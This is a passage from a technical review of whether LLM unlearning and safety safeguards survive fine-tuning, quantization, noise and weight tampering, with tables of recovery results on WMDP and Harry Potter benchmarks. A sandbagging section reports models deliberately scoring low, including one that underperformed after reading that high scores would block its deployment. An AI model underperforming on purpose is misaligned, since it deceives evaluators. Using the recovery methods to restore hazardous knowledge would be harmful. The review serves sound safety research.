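They explain this by the curved path of gradient descent. Suppose the fine-tuning gradient g starts exactly perpendicular to the directions in which safety is sensitive to weight changes. After training for a short time t, the model has moved by −tg, plus a correction of ½t²(∇g)g because the gradient changes along the way. This correction can point into the sensitive directions even though g does not. Movement in those directions then grows with t², and the damage grows with the square of that movement, or t⁴. Doubling the training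 time would multiply the damage by 16, so a safeguard could seem unaffected for a while and then fail quickly.

The t⁴ result applies only early in training, and only if the correction points into the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues didn't measure whether it does, because the calculation still requires too much computation. To test whether safety depends on only a few directions, they computed gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed them to 4,096 dimensions and found that a few eigenvalues of the resulting matrix dominated. But if each answer contributes one gradient, the matrix can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so the small sample guarantees some of that concentration. They also treated each part of the network separately, which leaves out interactions between parts like those that Granziol and Juarev found to be large in the Hessian.

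Their more direct evidence comes from fine-tuning two small models on seven datasets and calculating how much of each resulting weight change lay in the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, bad medical advice and risky financial advice produced about as much overlap with those directions as openly harmful data did, while harmless datasets mostly produced much less. One set of apparently harmless instructions, selected because its gradients resembled those of harmful data, increased harmfulness without a clearly larger overlap. The relationship between overlap and harmfulness also didn't hold for LoRA. So the direction of a weight change helps somewhat to predict the damage to safety, but this overlap score doesn't capture everything that matters about the direction.

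### How far does a guarantee reach?

Nobody can test every direction in billions of dimensions, but a proof can cover them all at once. Chen, Wei and colleagues used one from randomized smoothing, a technique that researchers first developed to protect image classifiers against small malicious changes to pictures. Let p be a model's average score, between 0 and 1, over many copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Now move the original weights by a distance D in any direction and make noisy copies of the result. Their average score is at least

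Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The formula describes the worst case, where a flat boundary separates models that work from models that don't. If 90% of the noisy copies work, the boundary is 1.28σ from the original weights, because 90% of a bell curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations. An attacker who moves the weights straight towards the boundary pushes more of the noisy copies across it. After a move of 1.28σ, the model is on the boundary and only half its noisy copies work.

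Chen, Wei and colleagues take the bound as a reason to make basins wider, since a larger σ gives a larger guarantee. But the distances are extremely small. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the value they gave for the edge of Qwen2.5-7B's basin, the guaranteed score is 0.83 at a distance of 0.001, 0.61 at 0.003, 0.5 at about 0.0038 and 0.02 at 0.01. These scores were calculated for this report and are not results from their experiments. Changing a single weight by 0.004 would bring the guarantee below one half.

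In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion weights, noise with the same σ has a length of about 260, roughly 68,000 times the distance at which the guarantee falls to 0.5. The two figures are compatible because the noise is spread over billions of directions. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) points out that the variance of Gaussian noise along any one fixed direction doesn't depend on how many parameters the model has. The noise therefore moves the model only about 0.003 along whichever direction an attacker chooses, so surviving it is very little evidence that the model would survive a longer move in that direction.

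Raising p hardly helps. Even if 99.9% of the noisy copies worked, the guarantee would fall to 0.5 at a distance of about 0.009. Actual training moves models much further, as the measured lengths show. The unlearning figures come from Chen, Hsieh and colleagues.

| Weight change | Model | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee falls to 0.5 (p = 0.9, σ = 0.003) | 7.6 billion weights | 0.0038 |
| Unlearning by four gradient-based methods | Llama-3.2-1B and 3B | 0.57 to 1.5 |
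| Fine-tuning | Pythia-2.8b | about 10 |
| Unlearning by RMU | Qwen2.5-14B | 26 |
| Random noise, σ = 0.003 | 7.6 billion weights | about 260 |
| DeepSeek's further training for reasoning | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 359 |

The models differ, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable. Even the shortest of these training updates is about 150 times the distance at which the guarantee falls to 0.5. To keep the guarantee at 0.5 over a distance of 0.57, with p still at 0.9, a model would have to tolerate noise with σ = 0.44, more than 70 times the level that left Qwen2.5-7B unable to write code.

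Fine-tuning, by contrast, is a small change relative to the size of the weights. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports the ratio of the change to the weights for two Qwen models. The ratio was about 0.0014 in both after reinforcement learning, and 0.0035 and 0.0094 after supervised fine-tuning. An update can be well under 1% of the size of the weights and still be far outside what the smoothing bound covers.

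A safeguard can survive weight changes larger than the guaranteed distance, because the bound assumes the worst possible arrangement. Bansal and colleagues used a version of this bound, based on the median instead of the average, to protect watermarks. They trained a classifier to give prearranged labels to a set of unusual images, so that the owner could recognise a stolen copy, and added noise during that training to make the watermark more durable. With σ = 1, they could guarantee 51% accuracy on those images after any weight change of length 1, but only 5% at 1.2. Fine-tuning moved the weights more than 1 in less than half a pass through the data. After 50 passes, accuracy on the watermark images was still 100% in the owner's check, which used the median over many noisy copies.

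That result came from a small network. *Cert-LAS* (2026), which adapts the approach to image generators, describes existing methods for certifying watermarks against weight changes as designed for small classifiers.

A more basic obstacle to using the bound for safeguards is that it covers the noise-averaged model, not the model someone actually runs. When Bansal and colleagues tested the same fine-tuned classifier without adding noise, its accuracy on the watermark images was 9.4%, not 100%. The owner of a watermark runs the check and can add the noise, but an attacker with an open-weight language model decides how to run it and can leave out any noise that would keep the safeguard working.

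## How easily does unlearned knowledge come back?

The available guarantees cover only a tiny fraction of the distance that ordinary training moves a model's weights, so researchers test whether unlearning lasts by trying to reverse it. In a relearning test, they train the unlearned model a little further and check whether its score on the removed knowledge rises. Other tests just round the weights or add noise to them, without any training.

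### Recovery or new learning?

A model's score can rise in a relearning test because the knowledge survived in the weights and the extra training made it accessible again, or because unlearning removed the knowledge and the training taught it again.

Relearning speed helps to tell erased knowledge from knowledge that is stored but inaccessible. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) traces the idea to psychology, which distinguishes what a person has stored from what they can access. People often relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, and early neural networks showed the same effect. In some of these networks, training on unrelated associations restored forgotten ones.

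But an unlearned model's climb from 26% to 60% in 30 training steps is evidence of recovery only if a model that never had the knowledge would take much longer. The ideal comparison is a model retrained from scratch without the relevant data, which usually costs too much to train.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a relearning test can mislead without a control model that never had the knowledge. The experiment used a multiple-choice version of TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors, and Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, which therefore could not know anything about them. After training on some of the questions, Phi-1.5 did significantly better on the others, a gain that would have looked like recovered knowledge in an unlearned model. The paper attributes the gain to spurious correlations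 in the benchmark, which let a model guess answers it never learned. TOFU also has ten questions per author, so shared facts could have helped if questions about the same author appeared in both the training and test sets.

Even a prompt can supply a model with answers. Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama model until it had memorised the WMDP biology test, then searched for a string of text that helped the copy answer the questions. Putting that string before the questions raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%, even though the original had never undergone unlearning.

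Relearning tests can also make unlearning look better than it is. Feng and colleagues found that relearning tended to need fewer examples when the examples had the same format as the unlearning data, so a tester who uses a different format may wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran relearning tests on 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B and describes two more ways to be misled. Some versions improved little because unlearning had hardly changed them. Others seemed to resist relearning only because unlearning had ruined the whole model. By contrast, a version unlearned with RMU, the method that disrupts a model's internal activations on hazardous text, regained an average of 27 percentage points on the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions.

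### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, test whether unlearned facts remain in a model's weights. They unlearn two groups of facts that give no clues about each other, then retrain the model on one group and test it on the other. If the model now answers correctly about the second group, the retraining can't have taught it those facts, so they must still have been in the weights.

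Training on some facts can bring back others if the unlearning only taught the model a general habit of not answering questions of that kind. Retraining removes the habit, which makes all the facts it suppressed accessible again.

The design works only if the facts are independent. One dataset contained questions about the years of major twentieth-century events, since knowing when one event happened is little help in dating another. Deeb and Roger also used groups of MMLU subjects with little in common, and a version of WMDP from which they had filtered questions that shared information. The last dataset consisted of random birth years for random names, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. This dataset also let them check the test by retraining a model that had never seen any of the birth years. That model scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones, not far above guessing.

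They tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which trains the model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well. They considered only unlearned models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retain set. They measured recovery by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Practice with the question format helps both models, so its effect mostly cancels out.

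For knowledge from pretraining, this ratio was at least 88% with every method. The figure slightly overstates the recovery, because correct guesses count towards it. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a model that only guessed would have a ratio of 42%. A ratio of 88% would mean a score of 53%, which recovers about four fifths of the original model's lead over guessing.

Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still brought back much of the knowledge of dates. Unlearning can therefore make a model much less useful without removing the targeted knowledge.

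The results differed for the random birth years, where RMU still had a high ratio but the other two methods were below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which would make those facts easier to erase. They had only one dataset of this kind, but they recommend testing unlearning on pretrained knowledge, because facts added by fine-tuning can make a method look more durable than it is.

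They also worried that their test might miss facts that a model hides one at a time. To check, they taught a model birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. The unlearning didn't change the layers that held the knowledge, so the knowledge had to be intact. Unlearning cut accuracy on the forget set from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. The test recovered most of the hidden knowledge but not all, so failing to recover knowledge doesn't prove that it was removed.

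*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) separated the training data from the test questions a few months before Deeb and Roger did. Its relearning tests used data that doesn't directly answer the questions used for scoring. This is a weaker condition than independence, because related text can still provide useful background.

The criticism from Feng and colleagues in 2025 is therefore a bigger problem for most relearning tests than for Deeb and Roger's. It still partly applies to their WMDP questions, which may share background knowledge even after filtering, but much less to the dates. Feng and colleagues also accept that some unlearning is weak. They cite an experiment in which Łucki and colleagues used RMU to lower a model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on five texts from the retain set raised it back to 62.4%, and five texts can't have taught the model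 that much biology.

### How much training does it take?

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight versions per method and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to bring back the biology knowledge in 11 ways, five that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model's activations or weights.

The comparison shows that a model's resistance to prompts is a poor guide to what its weights contain. Unlearning had lowered the WMDP biology score from 70% to between 24% and 32% in the best model from each of eight methods. The most effective prompts raised it to between 27% and 39%, while tampering raised it to between 57% and 71% for seven of the methods. Tampering raised it to only 36% for TAR, which was designed to resist tampering, but that model had lost much of its fluency. Fine-tuning raised the score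 at least as much as the best prompt did on 64 of the 65 models.

All the fine-tuning took 16 steps or fewer. Some of it used biology papers, including papers from the forget set, so new learning could explain part of the gains. It is unlikely to explain most of them, because one step is very little training, yet it raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues published a comparison of how many training steps unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct needed to relearn enough to pass 60% on the WMDP biology questions. They tested five learning rates with three runs each. The table gives the averages for the standard unlearning methods and the unmodified model. NPO, or negative preference optimization, treats the forget set as rejected answers, and SimNPO is a variant of it. ELM stands for Erasure of Language Memory. Where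 a model never passed 60%, the table gives its score after 510 steps, apparently the limit.

| Model | Starting score | Steps at the lowest learning rate | Steps at the other four rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 48% | 93 | 10–30 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 20–33 |
| Representation rerouting | 25% | 300 | 23–33 |
| RMU | 26% | not reached (56%) | 23–40 |
| Representation noising | 33% | not reached (47%) | 30–40 |
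| SimNPO | 34% | not reached (50%) | 30–63 |
| NPO | 28% | not reached (51%) | 40–66 |
| Gradient difference | 23% | not reached (44%) | 50–223 |

The unmodified model started at 48%, so it also needed training to pass 60%. That training must have added something that unlearning never took away, such as new biology or practice with the test format. Only the extra steps an unlearned model needed, compared with the unmodified model, therefore count as undoing the unlearning. ELM started 28 points lower than the unmodified model but needed at most 10 extra steps at each of the four higher learning rates, and RMU needed at most 13. A model that has to learn the subject from scratch should take much longer, and at the highest rate a model trained on filtered data did take more than twice as long as any of these models.

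Gradient difference looks more durable, taking an average of 223 steps to pass 60% at the second-lowest rate, but the standard deviation is 248. Such a large spread could arise if two runs passed 60% after about 80 steps and the third never did. At the three highest rates, it needed 50 to 90 steps.

Five of the seven methods never reached 60% at the lowest learning rate, so a test at only that rate would have made most of them seem successful. Even so, RMU, NPO and SimNPO ended above the unmodified model's starting score. An attacker can also choose a higher rate, and a few dozen extra steps take very little compute.

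### Rounding the weights

If unlearned knowledge returns after any fine-tuning, the model may have learned it from the new training. Rounding the weights avoids this doubt because it adds no information about the forget set. People routinely round a model's weights, a process called quantization, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Each weight can take 256 possible values at 8 bits and 16 at 4 bits.

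Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that quantization, a routine procedure that rounds a model's weights to lower precision, can undo unlearning. They fine-tuned models on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then trained them to forget the text using NPO or gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forget set badly. They used each method alone and with one of two protections for the model's other abilities: further training on the retain set, or a penalty for changing the model's predictions on it. The models unlearned with protection kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget before quantization, and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits.

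The scores below measure how closely each model reproduced the text of the novels.

| Model | Before rounding | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent with prediction penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
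| NPO with prediction penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

The model in the second row is a control, which most relearning tests lack. It went through the same fine-tuning without the novels, and rounding didn't help it reproduce them. (It scores above zero because even a model that hasn't memorised a passage will get some of the words right.) Two of the unlearned models had similar scores before rounding, 12.4 and 13.0, but could recite the novels afterwards. So matching a retrained model's scores doesn't prove that an unlearned model has forgotten.

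Gradient ascent without protection scored zero at every precision, but it also scored zero on the retain set, so the model had lost the knowledge it was meant to keep as well. Rounding methods that use sample text to adjust the levels restored about as much of the news articles as simple rounding did.

Zhang and colleagues explain the effect by the small size of the weight changes. Unlearning methods usually have learning rates at least ten times lower than those of ordinary training, to avoid damaging the model, so each weight barely moves. Rounding replaces a weight w with the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

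rounded weight = Δ × round(w / Δ), where Δ = (largest weight) / 2^(bits − 1)

Suppose the largest weight is 0.8 and unlearning moves another weight from 0.31 to 0.30. With 4 bits, the rounding step Δ is 0.1, so both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, Δ is 0.00625, so the old value rounds to 0.3125, the new one rounds to 0.3, and the change remains. *QUAIL* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method that takes rounding into account, gives the same explanation.

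This is probably only part of the explanation, because a small change can also move a weight across the boundary between two rounding levels. Suppose unlearning raises each of 1,000 weights by 0.01, and the weights are spread evenly between boundaries that are 0.1 apart. After rounding, about 900 weights are the same as in the rounded original model, but about 100 are higher by 0.1. The changes still add up to about 10, and the weight distance between the two models grows from 0.32 to 1. So rounding makes most of the weights identical but doesn't cancel the update as a whole.

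But rounding also adds an error to every weight. In this example the error averages 0.025, more than twice the change that unlearning made. The original knowledge may tolerate such errors better than the suppression does.

Zhang and colleagues tried to fix the problem by using a higher learning rate and updating only the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. With the prediction penalty, this lowered the 4-bit score for reproducing the novels from 75.6 to 16.4 for gradient ascent and from 70.9 to 16.1 for NPO. Both models also lost about 15 points on knowledge from the retain set after their weights were rounded. A version of gradient ascent with retain-set training lost nearly all its accuracy on tests of truthfulness and factual knowledge. The results also depended heavily on the settings.

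### Does random noise work too?

If rounding errors can break the suppression, random noise of about the same size should be able to as well. The closest experiments are on sandbagging, where a model deliberately scores lower on a test than it could. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added Gaussian noise to the weights of sandbagging models at many levels up to σ = 0.01 and recorded the best score.

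Scores rose in every model that had been told to give wrong answers. On WMDP, noise multiplied the score of a prompted Mistral-7B by 2.5. It tripled the score of another Mistral-7B that was "password-locked", meaning trained to hide its knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. Picking the best of many noisy copies would raise any model's score a little, but for models not made to underperform, the same procedure never raised the average score by more than 14%.

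These ratios don't show how much ability came back. A model that picks wrong answers on purpose scores lower than it would by guessing, so noise can raise its score just by making its answers random. In one case the score rose tenfold, so it must have started below 10% on a multiple-choice test. The most convincing result comes from maths problems with open answers. After finding a note saying that a high score would prevent its deployment, Mistral Large solved only two thirds of 30 problems. Two copies with added noise solved all of them, and neither mentioned the note in its reasoning.

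Noise worked less well in later tests. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) chose the noise level on one set of questions and measured its effect on others. In four models told to do badly, noise changed WMDP scores by −6 to +19 points. In two password-locked models, accuracy with noise was only about 16%, compared with 58% and 51% when the models were shown five solved examples. Part of the disagreement may be because Tice and colleagues reported the best noisy copy, while Niyigaba and colleagues reported the average of five trials.

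Niyigaba and colleagues also tested two models with "circuit breaking", the approach behind representation rerouting, which is one of the unlearning methods in the tables above. These models scored 0.0% and 0.1% with noise, but 58% and 29% after fine-tuning, so at least some of the ability was still there even though noise didn't reveal it.

Neither study tested an unlearned model, so whether random weight noise restores unlearned knowledge seems to be an open question. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) ran a related test, changing an unlearned model's activations rather than its weights. Random changes produced small, inconsistent gains, while a change in a direction derived from a different set of facts recovered much more.

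Random noise in the weights probably won't restore unlearned knowledge. It hardly moves a model along any one direction, so it can't reverse the unlearning update, and it could restore the knowledge only if the suppression is more fragile than the knowledge itself. Adding noise as large as the errors from 4-bit rounding to an unlearned model would show why rounding restores the knowledge. If the noise restored it too, fragile suppression would be enough to explain the rounding result. If not, the levels that the rounded models share must matter.

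### Suppressed or removed?

Deeb and Roger give removal a precise meaning. Suppose a model knows that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, and a developer wants it to forget this. The developer has removed the fact if, apart from chance, the weights after unlearning would be the same had the true answer been 1949. In the language of information theory, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y is zero:

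I(U(θ); Y) = 0

One successful recovery is enough to rule out removal, as long as the test didn't supply the answer itself.

By this definition, the common unlearning methods mostly suppress knowledge rather than remove it, at least when they leave the model useful. The best evidence is that training on other dates brought back the unlearned dates, and rounding alone brought back the novels, because neither test supplied the answers. The WMDP results also suggest suppression, but they can't show how much knowledge survived, since some of the training may have taught biology. The random birth years remain a possible exception, but it doesn't extend to everything learned through fine-tuning, because the models had learned the novels that way too.

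Deeb and Roger point out that safety may not require removing information, only making it hard enough to access. Suppression can do that when users can only prompt the model through a company's interface. In Che and colleagues' tests, even the best prompts recovered little. Suppression offers much less protection once people can download the weights. Someone who rounds the weights to run the model on a laptop may restore the knowledge without realizing it.

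## Does distance from the original weights make unlearning last?

Unlearning usually leaves a model's weights very close to where they started. The gradient-based methods that Chen, Hsieh and colleagues tested on small models moved the weights less than ordinary fine-tuning usually does. Unlearned knowledge may come back so easily because the original model, which still has it, is so near. If so, a developer could make unlearning last by moving the weights farther. Researchers have tested this idea by measuring the distance between the original and unlearned weights, and by checking the performance of models that lie between the two. The second method comes from research on mode connectivity, the existence of low-loss paths between trained models.

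### Paths between trained networks

Training the same network twice from different random starting weights usually produces two models that are about equally accurate but far apart in weight space. The models seem to lie in separate low-error regions, because models on the straight line between them perform badly. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, measured the error along this line for image classifiers on CIFAR-10. For VGG-16, the test error in the middle of the line reached 90%, which is no better than guessing. For two newer designs, it reached 80% and 66%.

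They then found that a path with a single bend can avoid the bad region. Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights of the two trained networks and b the weights at the bend. As t goes from 0 to 1, the path is

φ(t) = 2[(0.5 − t)w₁ + tb] for t up to 0.5

φ(t) = 2[(1 − t)b + (t − 0.5)w₂] for t from 0.5

The path starts at w₁, reaches b at t = 0.5 and ends at w₂. Training changes only b. Each step picks a random t, computes the loss of the network at φ(t), and shifts b to lower that loss. A smooth curve works too:

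φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)b + t²w₂

With either shape, training loss and test error stayed nearly constant along the whole path. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018) reports the same discovery, made independently with a method from quantum chemistry.

There are many such paths. Garipov and colleagues trained two one-bend paths between the same two VGG-16 networks, which were 50 apart, and the bends ended up 29.6 apart. The networks along a path also compute different functions, so they aren't just rescaled copies of each other. Combining the predictions of one endpoint with those of a network partway along the path reduced the error, which could not happen if the two networks always agreed.

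Networks that share part of their training can be connected by a straight line as well. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy on the same data in a different random order. They defined the barrier between the copies as the highest error on the line minus the average error of the endpoints:

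barrier = max E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)]

Here E is the error rate and the maximum is over α from 0 to 1. If two networks have errors of 8% and 10%, and the worst network on the line between them has an error of 40%, the barrier is 31 percentage points. They tested 30 networks along each line and counted the copies as linearly connected if the barrier was below 2 percentage points.

When the copies split before any training, the error along the straight line between them rose to the level of guessing in every network except the smallest. But copies made after 3% of training for a small CIFAR-10 network, or 20% for a larger ImageNet network, were linearly connected. The shorter training after the split doesn't explain this, because two of the networks gave the same result when each copy got a full-length training run after the split.

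An unlearned model starts as a copy of the fully trained one, so we should expect a straight low-loss path back to the original unless unlearning changes the model drastically.

### What a straight path implies about mechanisms

Two networks can be equally accurate but rely on different features of their inputs. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) added a small box to CIFAR-10 pictures, whose position indicated the class. A network trained on these pictures learned to look for the box, while a network trained on plain pictures had to recognise the object. A curved low-loss path connected the two networks, but the straight line between them had a barrier, even after the researchers reordered the units of one network to match the other.

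Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss path connects two networks, even after accounting for symmetries such as reordering neurons, the networks must use different mechanisms. They prove this for a simplified case with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger networks. They also note that networks with different mechanisms can still be connected by a straight low-loss path, so such a path doesn't prove that two networks work in the same way.

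They also tried to stop a network from relying on the box by fine-tuning it, which is close to what unlearning attempts. In one version, 60% of the original training pictures contained a box, and the fine-tuning used 2,500 plain pictures. Afterwards the network labelled 75.8% of plain pictures correctly. But when the researchers replaced the picture behind the box with one from another class, the network still gave the answer that matched the box 90.1% of the time. It had learned to classify plain pictures, but the old mechanism was intact. Gentle fine-tuning like this generally left the network linearly connected to the original. Fine-tuning with a large learning rate created a barrier between the two and reduced the reliance on the box.

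Their own method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, deliberately creates a barrier by raising the loss at points on the line between the old and new weights. It also trains the network to represent pictures with and without boxes similarly. The method cut the 90.1% to 8.8%, about the level of guessing, and lowered accuracy on plain pictures by less than two percentage points.

### Recovery without any forgotten data

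Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, tested whether distance and barriers predict how well unlearning lasts. They used image classifiers small enough that they could retrain them from scratch as a control. Their main network was a ResNet-18 trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and they tried to make it forget 500 of them.

Siddiqui and colleagues chose unusual aeroplane pictures, which a network often gets wrong unless it has memorised them. A network can label an ordinary photograph of an aeroplane correctly without having trained on it, so making a network forget such photographs has almost no measurable effect. The model retrained from scratch labelled just under half of the unusual pictures correctly.

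Several unlearning methods brought the original network's accuracy on these pictures down to about the same level. The researchers then trained the unlearned networks further on the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten pictures. For some methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. The retrained model's accuracy barely changed after the same further training. The retain set therefore couldn't have taught the networks the missing labels, and the unlearned networks must have kept that information in their weights.

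The methods that failed this way included circuit breaking, random relabelling (which trains on the forget set with random labels) and SCRUB (which pushes predictions on the forget set away from the original model's). The result was even clearer when the forget set contained unusual pictures from all ten classes. The retrained model then scored very low before and after the further training, but many unlearned networks again reached nearly 100% afterwards. A network unlearned with SCRUB recovered somewhat less when the researchers trained it further on new pictures from the test set instead of the retain set. The tamper-resistant method TAR added no resistance in these experiments.

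Two older methods held up better. One trains on the retain set while steadily shrinking all the weights, and the other trains on it with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. Training on the retain set alone didn't make the network forget at all. The two methods moved the weights farther than the fragile ones did, and there was a barrier on the straight line back to the original. SCRUB moved the weights only a little, and its line had no barrier. A barrier also separated the retrained model from the original, even though both started from the same random weights.

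### Pushing the weights away

Siddiqui and colleagues based three unlearning methods on this pattern. Weight distortion adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02 to every weight and then repairs the network by training it on the retain set. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the noise vector has a length of about 66. Weight distance regularisation trains on the retain set and directly rewards distance from the original weights. The third method adapts connectivity-based fine-tuning by raising the loss at the midpoint between the original and the unlearned network.

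The first two methods resisted relearning much better than the earlier ones. The third created the largest barrier but moved the weights relatively little, and it was less resistant on CIFAR-10. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that distance predicts resistance more reliably than linear connectivity does. It makes sense that a barrier would protect poorly, because it blocks only the straight line, which fine-tuning doesn't have to follow. Garipov and colleagues had shown that low-loss paths can go around such barriers.

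The ranking didn't hold for every dataset and network. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, connectivity-based fine-tuning was significantly resistant to relearning. On ResNet-34, which has nearly twice as many weights as ResNet-18, weight distance regularisation failed to prevent relearning. The researchers had kept the settings from ResNet-18 and suspect that they didn't suit the larger network.

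The most resistant methods also had the lowest test accuracy. This is a reason for caution, because *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* found that ruined models can seem resistant too. Siddiqui and colleagues present the loss of accuracy as a trade-off that future methods might improve.

Most of the unlearning runs took about two and a half hours, nearly as long as the roughly three hours it took to train the original network. A network that is badly damaged by noise and then trained for that long on the retain set has in effect relearned much of its task without the forgotten pictures. This relearning may be what makes the unlearning last, with the distance from the original weights only a by-product. A language model's developer could not afford to repeat five sixths of pretraining, but could instead repair a noisy model by training it to imitate an unlearned one.

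### Paths between unlearned language models

Cheng and Amiri (2026) applied these tools to language models in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*. They call their framework "mode connectivity in unlearning" (MCU). Minor Component Unlearning, an unrelated method described below, has the same abbreviation.

Their paths run between two unlearned versions of the same model, θ₁ and θ₂, and every point on a path has to meet two conditions:

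L_retain(φ(t)) ≤ (1 − t)L_retain(θ₁) + tL_retain(θ₂)

L_forget(φ(t)) ≥ (1 − t)L_forget(θ₁) + tL_forget(θ₂)

Along the path, the loss must stay low on the retain set and high on the forget set. A barrier on the forget set is therefore a dip in the loss, where the model does better on the data it was meant to forget.

They tested 16 models on each path with standard benchmark scores. On MUSE, a benchmark that tests unlearning of news articles and the Harry Potter novels, they found smooth paths between models unlearned with NPO or SimNPO, and forgetting and usefulness both stayed good along these paths. They also found smooth paths for gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU, but some of those paths joined models that had unlearned badly. Smooth paths aren't surprising here, since both endpoints start from the same fully trained model.

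Barriers were lower in larger models and for larger forget sets. The table gives the highest barrier for models with one, three and eight billion weights. Each figure averages several measures of forgetting, so the figures are useful mainly for comparison with each other.

| Share of the data to forget | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.1 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 8.2 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
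| 10% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

This fits the finding that larger models have wider basins, but Cheng and Amiri report that the smoother paths came with worse unlearning. Two models that have forgotten very little are easy to connect by a smooth path because both still behave much like the original.

The training procedure also affected the barriers. The highest barrier between two runs that differed only in their random choices averaged 3.0. It averaged 8.8 when one of the runs used curriculum learning, which presents examples in a planned order, and 8.1 when one used an optimiser that takes curvature into account. Cheng and Amiri conclude that such pairs probably end up in separate basins.

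Models in the same basin can answer questions about equally well but differ greatly in how much they reveal about their training data. Along one path between two models that had unlearned news articles with RMU, the scores for recitation, knowledge and usefulness hardly changed, but a privacy score swung between +100 and −100. This score measures how well an observer could tell that the forget set had been in the training data, and the ideal is zero.

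How long unlearning lasts can vary within a basin too. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) unlearned WMDP knowledge from a 7-billion-weight model using either the whole forget set or a random 5% of it. With NPO, the full set lowered the model's score on the biology questions from 64.7% to 25.9%, and the small set lowered it to 27.5%. Forgetting stayed nearly constant along the straight line between the two unlearned models' weights. But when they fine-tuned both models on school maths problems, the biology knowledge returned faster and more fully in the model trained to forget with the small set. The difference was less clear in some other tests.

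These results help reconcile the two main studies, which seem to disagree about straight low-loss paths. Siddiqui and colleagues treat a straight path from the unlearned model to the original as a sign of fragility, because it leads to a model that still has the knowledge. Cheng and Amiri mostly studied paths from one unlearned model to another, where every good model has a low score on the forget set. Those paths show that separate unlearning runs reached similar places, but don't measure how far those places are from the original or how easily training can undo the unlearning.

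### Along the line from the original

Cheng and Amiri also tested models whose weights lay on the straight line between the original model and each unlearned one. A model could behave almost like the original for much of the line, with most of the forgetting happening over a short stretch after that. Models tended to lose the ability to recite the text before they lost knowledge of its content, a pattern they describe as "first suppress, then unlearn".

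As with random noise, scoring based only on the most probable token may make the change look more sudden than it is. But late forgetting would help explain why unlearning is so fragile. If forgetting happened entirely over the last fifth of the line, moving the weights back by a fifth of the distance would be enough to undo it. For the one-billion-weight Llama model that Chen, Hsieh and colleagues unlearned with NPO, that distance would be about 0.15.

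Cheng and Amiri also used straight lines to compare unlearned models with retrained ones. Most unlearning methods produced models with no smooth line to the retrained model on the measures of forgetting, which by the conjecture of Lubana and colleagues suggests that these methods work differently from retraining. NPO was the exception on TOFU, and Cheng and Amiri take this as evidence that its mechanism resembles retraining. That inference relies on the converse of the conjecture, which isn't guaranteed. A simpler explanation for the smooth line is that the two models share all their pretraining, because "retraining" in TOFU repeats only the fine-tuning on the invented authors. Siddiqui and colleagues retrained their image classifiers from random weights and found a barrier.

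### Averaging unlearned models

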